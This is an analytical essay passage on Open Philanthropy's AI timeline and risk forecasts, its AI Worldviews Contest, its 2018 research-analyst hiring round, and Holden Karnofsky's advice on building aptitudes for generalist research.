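Open Philanthropy later set up a cause prioritization team for its work on global catastrophic risks. The team compared grants on AI with grants on biosecurity and produced quick cost-effectiveness estimates across the organisation's programmes. Because each result depended on assumptions about timelines and risk, and staff disagreed about both, the team considered regularly surveying senior colleagues for their estimates. It didn't require applicants to have any particular background knowledge, but expected those who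 understood AI models and the field to do better. Less than a year earlier, most of its members had been working on global health and wellbeing. This is a very literal application of Karnofsky's advice, though outsiders can check much less of a quick internal estimate than of Cotra's 200 pages.

### Did the forecasts control the funding?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its money. He objected to the median timeline of about 30 years in Cotra's report and the 5% risk estimate in Carlsmith's. He recalled staff telling him in person that these reports represented the outlook that would decide whether his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), received funding. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines, or a risk estimate above 10%, had controlled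 substantial sums before ChatGPT.

He also accused Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". A forecaster who splits a disaster into many steps and multiplies their probabilities can reach a low number even if none of the probabilities sounds extreme. Six steps at 60% each, for example, give less than 5%. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people may underestimate how much those earlier steps should raise the probabilities of the later ones.

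Several people on LessWrong disputed his account of the funding. One, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that "~30 years" and "~10%" fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research. Another believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work designed for scenarios in which AI arrived sooner and the risk was higher than those figures, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios.

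For example, suppose a grantmaker thinks AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, and that a dollar does ten times as much good if it does. The early scenario then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of expected value, and the late one contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. More than half the expected value comes from a scenario the grantmaker considers unlikely, and the median arrival date has almost no effect on this result.

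The best evidence for this defence is from 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that his belief in at least a 10% chance by 2036 was important to giving AI such a high priority. He wrote this years before anyone had a reason to defend the organisation's record, so it is more reliable than recollections from 2025. The claim about where most of the money went is one person's impression. A list of grants would show the sums but not which forecast the grantmaker had in mind.

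Yudkowsky did not accept small probabilities as an excuse. He compared citing them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as passengers start moving towards the lifeboats. He also argued that a funder who thinks the danger is distant gets harmless-looking papers, because researchers know what pays. However, the researcher from the funded centre remembered asking Open Philanthropy for its view on a question, which its representative declined to give so that grantees would not adapt their opinions to it.

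That discretion may have made the misunderstanding worse. Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared publicity would draw others into AI development. If staff and advisers kept their shorter estimates private while Cotra published hers, outsiders would take hers for the organisation's. Open Philanthropy has since stated that it has no institutional view on AI, which may be accurate, but people were always going to infer one.

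The defence also weakens the case for generalists. If grants barely depended on the median, a year of work on the median was less useful than its sponsors expected. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, suggested in 2021 that moving everyone from 2050 to 2032 might change few decisions, Cotra disagreed and said that it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. In her interview, she said she expected the best opportunities for AI spending to come five or ten years before transformative AI, which suggests how the date could matter. That window would open in the 2040s if transformative AI arrived in 2050, but would run from 2022 to 2027 if it arrived in 2032. A funder that believed the later date could reasonably have saved money and been slow to build up a field at the wrong time. It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy did so, since Cotra also reported that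 it was short of good projects rather than money.

Yudkowsky's inclusion of "Oxford EA" fared worse. The philosopher Toby Ord replied with the results of an exercise he had run in 2017, mostly with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The eight participants' median dates for artificial general intelligence were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date, 2034, looks better today than the 2052 that Cotra reached three years later with far more work. This doesn't show that informal guesses beat long reports, because Ord published the numbers only after they had started to look good, and the participants were forecasting a different milestone. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, also recalled that leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines in the same period, which proved much too short.

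The economic definition of transformative AI complicates every such judgment. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition required AI capable of raising world economic growth to 20–30% a year. He still considered about 2050 a reasonable median date for such AI, and his own median was 2045.

### A contest for critics

Open Philanthropy had already offered $225,000 for considerations that might change its thinking on AI timelines and risk, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). The contest received 135 entries, and the judges all worked for Open Philanthropy. Schukraft explained that the contest aimed to update the organisation's own thinking, and that outsiders would have found it harder to represent its point of view.

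| Prize | Winning entries |
|---|---|
| $50,000 each | *AGI and the EMH*; *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| $37,500 each | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*; *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
| $25,000 each | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*; *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |

All the prizes went to essays that made AI look less dangerous or further away. Yudkowsky later said this was predictable because institutions like criticism that tells them they have been too bold. One reader at the time was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be losing its sense of urgency just as the problem became most urgent. Schukraft replied under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) that the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more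 sceptical of the risks than they were. He added that the essays had not changed the judges' views very much.

His explanation is only partly convincing. The panelists' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% for artificial general intelligence by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070, which left plenty of room to argue for higher ones. If strong entries had been evenly split between arguing for higher and lower probabilities, the chance of six winners all falling on the same side would be 1 in 32. But they may not have been, and without knowing the split, one can't infer bias from the list of winners alone.

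Readers also disagreed about the quality of the winning essays. In *AGI and the EMH*, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, so either it was not coming soon or markets were wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already written a rebuttal, could not see why the judges rated the essay so highly. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest himself, defended it by arguing that investors have strong financial reasons to be right. Barnett doubted that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates, because hopes of high returns could lead people to save more and push rates down.

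*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, had a more technical weakness in how it combined many people's estimates for each step towards catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla objected that it treated the answers as independent, when someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Averaging their overall estimates gives 41%, while averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 25%, so the method lowers the estimated risk without any new information about AI.

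Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the organisation's AI worldview. Superforecasters in that tournament expected advanced AI much later than Cotra did. A reader called Muireall went through the essays that had attracted little notice and picked out *Disagreements with Bio Anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which had received one comment. It was by Marius Hobbhahn, who criticised Cotra's fixed growth rates.

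## Who can do this work, and how people train for it

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts to do this kind of research on its staff, and by December it had hired five people, according to Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the search, gives the fullest account of it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019) and is frank about what went wrong.

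### The 2018 hiring round

Applicants to Open Philanthropy first sent in a résumé. Those who passed that screen did three work tests from home (sample tasks used to judge applicants by their output), then had an interview, and then came in for a three-month trial. In *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, from March 2018, Karnofsky listed the tests as two timed questions, a set of conversation notes and an internal write-up of a possible grant. He told applicants that such work would count for far more than their degrees. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for their time on the tests. During the trial, they got a salary, health insurance and help with housing, and those who received no offer got three months' severance.

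More than 100 applicants to Open Philanthropy had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. It invited 17 to a paid three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of the 12, and hired a fifth person without a trial because their test results were so good. The 12 trials added up to three years of paid work, or nine months for each person hired from them.

Even after all the tests, Muehlhauser and his colleagues usually needed about two months of the trial to tell who would suit the job, and he doubted that they could get this much below four to six weeks. The main problem was that Open Philanthropy had never done much of the work it was hiring for, such as investigating the key premises of its cause prioritization, so it had no finished examples to show. It also lacked guides and training materials. Trialists found the programme stressful and did not know how their managers would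 judge them. In March 2018 Karnofsky had expected to lean heavily towards training in each analyst's first few months, but a year later Muehlhauser thought that the training materials could take years to complete.

He concluded that the supply of talent was strong and that his own organisation was weak at assessing and using it. That is a generous reading of the rejections and may be correct, but a strong résumé is poor evidence that someone can do undefined research. An employer that needs two months to recognise the right person would make much the same five hires whether many or very few of the 100 could have done the job.

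Muehlhauser also reported where the successful applicants came from.

| Group | Number | Heard of the job through several existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | at least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | at least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came from "cold" approaches to strangers. To infer from these figures that people who can do this work are already in or near effective altruism, we would need to know what share of all applicants came through the same networks. If 90% of the whole pool did, insiders did no better than anyone else. The tests may also have favored insiders. Muehlhauser thought that the grant exercise might have unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas, which Open Philanthropy's blind grading would not correct. The tests borrowed from GiveWell had been refined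 for years and seemed fairer and more reliable, but they had less to do with the job.

The last column counts everyone Muehlhauser thought had at least a 25% chance of not having applied, so it may overstate the loss. If the chance was 25% for each of three hires, the expected loss would be less than one person.

The larger gap is that he wrote only months after the hiring and had no record of how the five hires turned out. The round therefore doesn't show whether high scorers on the tests became good researchers, or whether the eight trialists who were not hired would have done just as well. It also gives little evidence about AI work in particular, because the one large project that nearly all trialists shared was an evaluation of the farm animal welfare programme. Cotra was not hired through this round, since she already worked at Open Philanthropy and was one of the likely managers for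 the new analysts. Open Philanthropy did not plan to repeat the exercise at that scale, and switched to a few trials a year, each tailored to the person.

The process could be discouraging for applicants. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* is a pseudonymous account by an applicant who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. After 20 applications to organisations connected with effective altruism, the applicant had no offer. The application for the Open Philanthropy job took 22 hours and ended at the conversation notes stage.

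### Aptitudes

In June 2021 Karnofsky published career advice that did not depend on getting any such job. He based it on aptitudes, which are kinds of skill that a person can build in many jobs and apply to many problems. A career path usually leads to a particular role on a particular problem, or cause. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he imagined two project managers. One hopes to manage projects at an effective altruist organisation, while the other just tries to find out whether they are good at managing projects. Twenty years later those organisations need no project managers, but an AI company has an odd new job that uses the same skills. The person who concentrated on getting good at project management is better placed to take it.

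He described nine profiles: running organisations, politics and bureaucracy, research on core longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security and academia. Generalist researchers fit the research profile, which he called one of the hardest to succeed at because it requires so much self-direction. His examples were Yudkowsky and Bostrom, most researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and the people who decide what 80,000 Hours should recommend.

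Someone can try this work in a job at a place like those, or in a field that teaches the right habits. Karnofsky suggested philosophy, mathematics, computer science or theoretical physics for conceptual questions and economics for empirical ones. He also liked jobs that involve many difficult bets, such as investing. Studying alone takes the least commitment. The person chooses a question, such as the odds of a nuclear winter this century or what is wrong with an influential essay, and studies it until they can form a view from their own reasoning. They then publish the view along with the reasoning and argue with whoever replies. The view doesn't have to be original, because writing out even a standard view in detail tends to uncover points that nobody has explained properly.

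Karnofsky gave four milestones for someone trying this work. The first, which he expected to be the hardest for many, is managing to put in the time and produce something. The second is believing they have made several new, valid points that matter. The third is agreement from at least a few people whose judgement they respect and who have thought seriously about the subject. The fourth is meeting people who might lead them to funding or a job.

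He guessed that someone with an excellent fit would mostly get there in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time route totals only 0.4 to 0.6 of a working year, so each part-time day would have to be as productive as 1.7 to 2.5 full-time days. His reason was that ideas develop in the background between sessions. This is plausible for a subject where people often get stuck, though he offered it as a "very rough impression/guess". The estimate is also hard to test, because anyone who takes longer can be judged not to have been an excellent fit.

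Two broader claims support the advice. First, Karnofsky thought that how well people do within an aptitude probably matters far more than which aptitude they choose, so an outstanding communicator does more good than a researcher who barely holds on to a job. He gave no data for this claim. As a rule of thumb, he suggested choosing the aptitude for which the fewest people are more in demand than you are. Second, he argued in the interview that people can rarely predict which cause or path will matter enough to outweigh how good they will be at it.

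The rule doesn't account for the number of jobs. Open Philanthropy had room for five analysts in 2018, so a person with an N of ten would have missed out, while an N of 200 wouldn't keep someone from getting a job in software engineering. If people also considered the number of openings, the rule would steer most able people away from generalist research. Karnofsky would probably not object, since he has never claimed that many people should do it.

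### The 2022 self-test

The following year, in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky turned the advice into a sequence with a stopping point at each stage:

1. Read one of the questions and imagine a free day to work on it. Stop if you can't picture what you would do.
2. Read enough background to start writing. Stop if the reading never seems to bring you closer to starting.
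3. Take a day for the question and do at least two hours of focused work. Stop if a couple more attempts also fail.
4. Find four weeks to spend mostly on the question and do about 60 focused hours, which is three hours a day, five days a week. Stop if it doesn't feel like work you can do.
5. Spend several months on a rough draft that argues for at least one useful point, and then see what others make of it.

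He expected most people to drop out during the first three stages, none of which requires leaving a job. The pace can be uneven. For example, someone could work four hours a week for three weeks and then seven hours a day for seven days, for a total of 61 hours.

The early stages of the self-test seem worthwhile compared with the hiring round. They take some reading and a few free days, and they test whether someone can make progress on a vague question without direction, which is much of the job. But someone who passes them is still a long way from being employable. Karnofsky says Open Philanthropy staff commonly did 35–40 focused hours a week. If the trialists worked at that rate, their managers needed to observe at least 300 hours of work to judge them, about five times what the self-test's fourth stage requires. People taking the self-test also have only their own judgment of their work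 until they finish the draft.

It may also wrongly reject some people who drift when alone but would do well with a manager and a weekly meeting. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky says that his 15-page drafts often start with four hours of failing to write the first paragraph, and that someone can lose a whole day to video games and still be on track. Somebody who has finished five projects knows that work usually picks up again after a day like that, but a newcomer on stage three lacks that experience and may wrongly conclude that they should stop.

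### Learning the work

*Learning By Writing* (2022) describes how Karnofsky learns a subject by writing about it early and then reading to fix what he wrote. He picks a claim that would matter if it were true, reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side, and immediately writes a defence of whatever he then believes. Next he lists the weaknesses in his case, investigates the one most likely to change his mind, and rewrites the claim or switches sides. He repeats this until he can't easily find more problems, then asks other people to look for them.

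For example, he began with the claim that life had steadily improved throughout history. His best charts covered only the last few centuries, so he looked at hunter-gatherers, and soon tried arguing that they had been better off than the farmers who followed them. He eventually rejected both claims. By writing early, he learned that his conclusion might depend heavily on evidence about violence and gender relations in early societies, and that checking another modern chart wouldn't change it.

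This method risks making people attached to the first thing they write. To counter this, Karnofsky deliberately argues the opposite side, which should help, though he doesn't claim to be as open to changing direction as he could be. The method is also slow and unpleasant. He can rarely predict when he will finish, and half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts.

Much of the difficulty comes from what Holden Karnofsky calls wicked problems, which are so vaguely defined that nobody can say in advance what a finished answer would look like. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, he reconstructs from memory his attempt in 2007 to explain GiveWell's first recommendations. He wanted to write that GiveWell had found the charity that saved the most lives per dollar, but realised that it hadn't. It would have been accurate to say that GiveWell had emailed 107 charities, heard back from 59 and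 picked the one that impressed it most, but that hardly seemed worth publishing. He then thought of claiming that the top charities were the ones with demonstrated impact, and began checking the websites of the 48 that had not replied. The first six took an hour. Three weeks later he was only 60% of the way through the list, when a slightly different claim would have made the search unnecessary.

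Karnofsky deliberately recommends habits for such problems that sound like vices. He advises people to be lazy, by changing a claim they can't defend or moving a hard sub-question to a list for later. They should also be impatient, and keep interrupting themselves to ask whether the current task matters and how long the project will take at the present pace. A little hubris helps them believe they have something to say when they have lost track of what it is. To protect themselves, they should aim for some progress on 95% of days rather than try to make up lost time with a heroic effort.

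Karnofsky also proposes a standard of rigour for work that no academic field will grade: how many hours a critic would need to show that a conclusion is far off in a particular direction or less certain than its author admits. For early GiveWell, he thought ten hours was a good target against a reasonably smart critic with no special knowledge. The standard is sensible, but serious errors can survive it. The one in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress did, because a critic in 2020 had very little data to show which way the estimate was wrong. Cotra contributed a tip to Karnofsky's list, which is to fill a gap with the shortest version of what you currently believe and leave it if nothing bothers you on rereading. This saves a lot of time, but a number that doesn't bother you can still change the answer by a decade.

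In 2019 Muehlhauser suggested that future applicants learn basic statistics, Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), microeconomics and how to criticise published studies. He recommended practising Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few guessed quantities) and calibration (being right about 70% of the time when 70% sure). He also wanted applicants to practise reasoning transparency, which means writing so that readers can see what each claim rests on and how sure the author is.

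His 2022 *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* gives advice on doing the research itself. Like Karnofsky, he favoured tackling the big question directly and skipping minor details. He advised researchers to give a numerical answer even if they can't fully justify it, and to show rough drafts to experienced people early. He expected people to succeed if they could split a vague question into its most important parts and learn technical material quickly.

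Most of this is hard to fault, but neither list mentions sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher varies each input to see how far the conclusion moves. Cotra's report needed this kind of test. The 2019 list comes close with the "value of information". The superforecasters' results on AI are also a reason to doubt how far calibration practice carries over.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser made a more contentious claim. He had come to think that single papers of under 100 pages usually add little to strategic understanding, and that he learned more from efforts of one to five person-years. A commenter replied that this sounded like a preference for more research over less, and that short papers let others criticise each piece before anyone builds on it. Muehlhauser's own example seemed to support the commenter, because Saif Khan's studies of the semiconductor supply chain came out as a series,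 and Muehlhauser saw real progress only at around the eighth. Muehlhauser answered that a series of short papers almost never works when different authors build on one another, because the context stays in the first author's head. The history of the timelines models is mixed evidence. Crox improved on Davidson's forecast with a short update, but he started from a long, fully published model. If Muehlhauser is right, the draft at the end of Karnofsky's self-test is mainly practice and is unlikely to change anyone's strategy.

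The evidence on whether any of this training works is mostly testimony. One reader, reviewing Karnofsky's advice on LessWrong, called it one of the few resources that had helped and said it made them more confident about continuing full-time alignment research. They also said it described many things they were already doing.

### Time, money and approval

Some readers of the 2021 advice thought it too safe. One wrote six months later that the advice had probably been bad for their plans, because it let them carry on much as before while vaguely building skills. They thought they should have asked what had to happen for AI to go well and worked on that. Another pointed to amateur pandemic forecasters who had outdone established experts within months, and expected the decisive period for AI to reward people who could drop everything. Karnofsky agreed that newcomers can rise quickly in new and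 neglected fields, including AI safety at the time, but replied that many opportunities would still go to people who had spent years reaching senior posts in governments and AI companies, or developing a deep understanding of the risks.

The objection becomes stronger as timelines shorten. Someone who starts the part-time route at the end of 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2029, within the range of dates forecasters now discuss for advanced AI. But the objection applies less to research than to politics or academia, because a researcher can work on the real question from the first day, as people do in the 2022 self-test.

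Money is a harder problem to solve. People with savings can much more easily take four free weeks and then spend several months drafting. Karnofsky called the four-week stage risky for this reason and invited people who needed help with it to get in touch. A commenter on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* described flying from Germany to San Francisco for a week of career advice and job-hunting, which cost 10–50% of their available savings. The 2018 trial paid its participants properly but had only 12 places. Setting aside one day a week costs less for anyone whose job allows it, but the wait for an answer is much longer.

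People who work alone also need a source of feedback. Karnofsky advises constant check-ins with a manager or an experienced colleague, but a newcomer has neither. In *Join a learning by writing group*, a reader proposed a group with a weekly call over four weeks as a substitute. Online forums are another source. Karnofsky counts upvotes and comments towards his third milestone, provided some come from people who have thought hard about the subject. He also allows for "dissidents", whose work others notice but the main organisations ignore. But attention is a weak signal of quality, and Hobbhahn's contest essay on Cotra's model attracted almost none.
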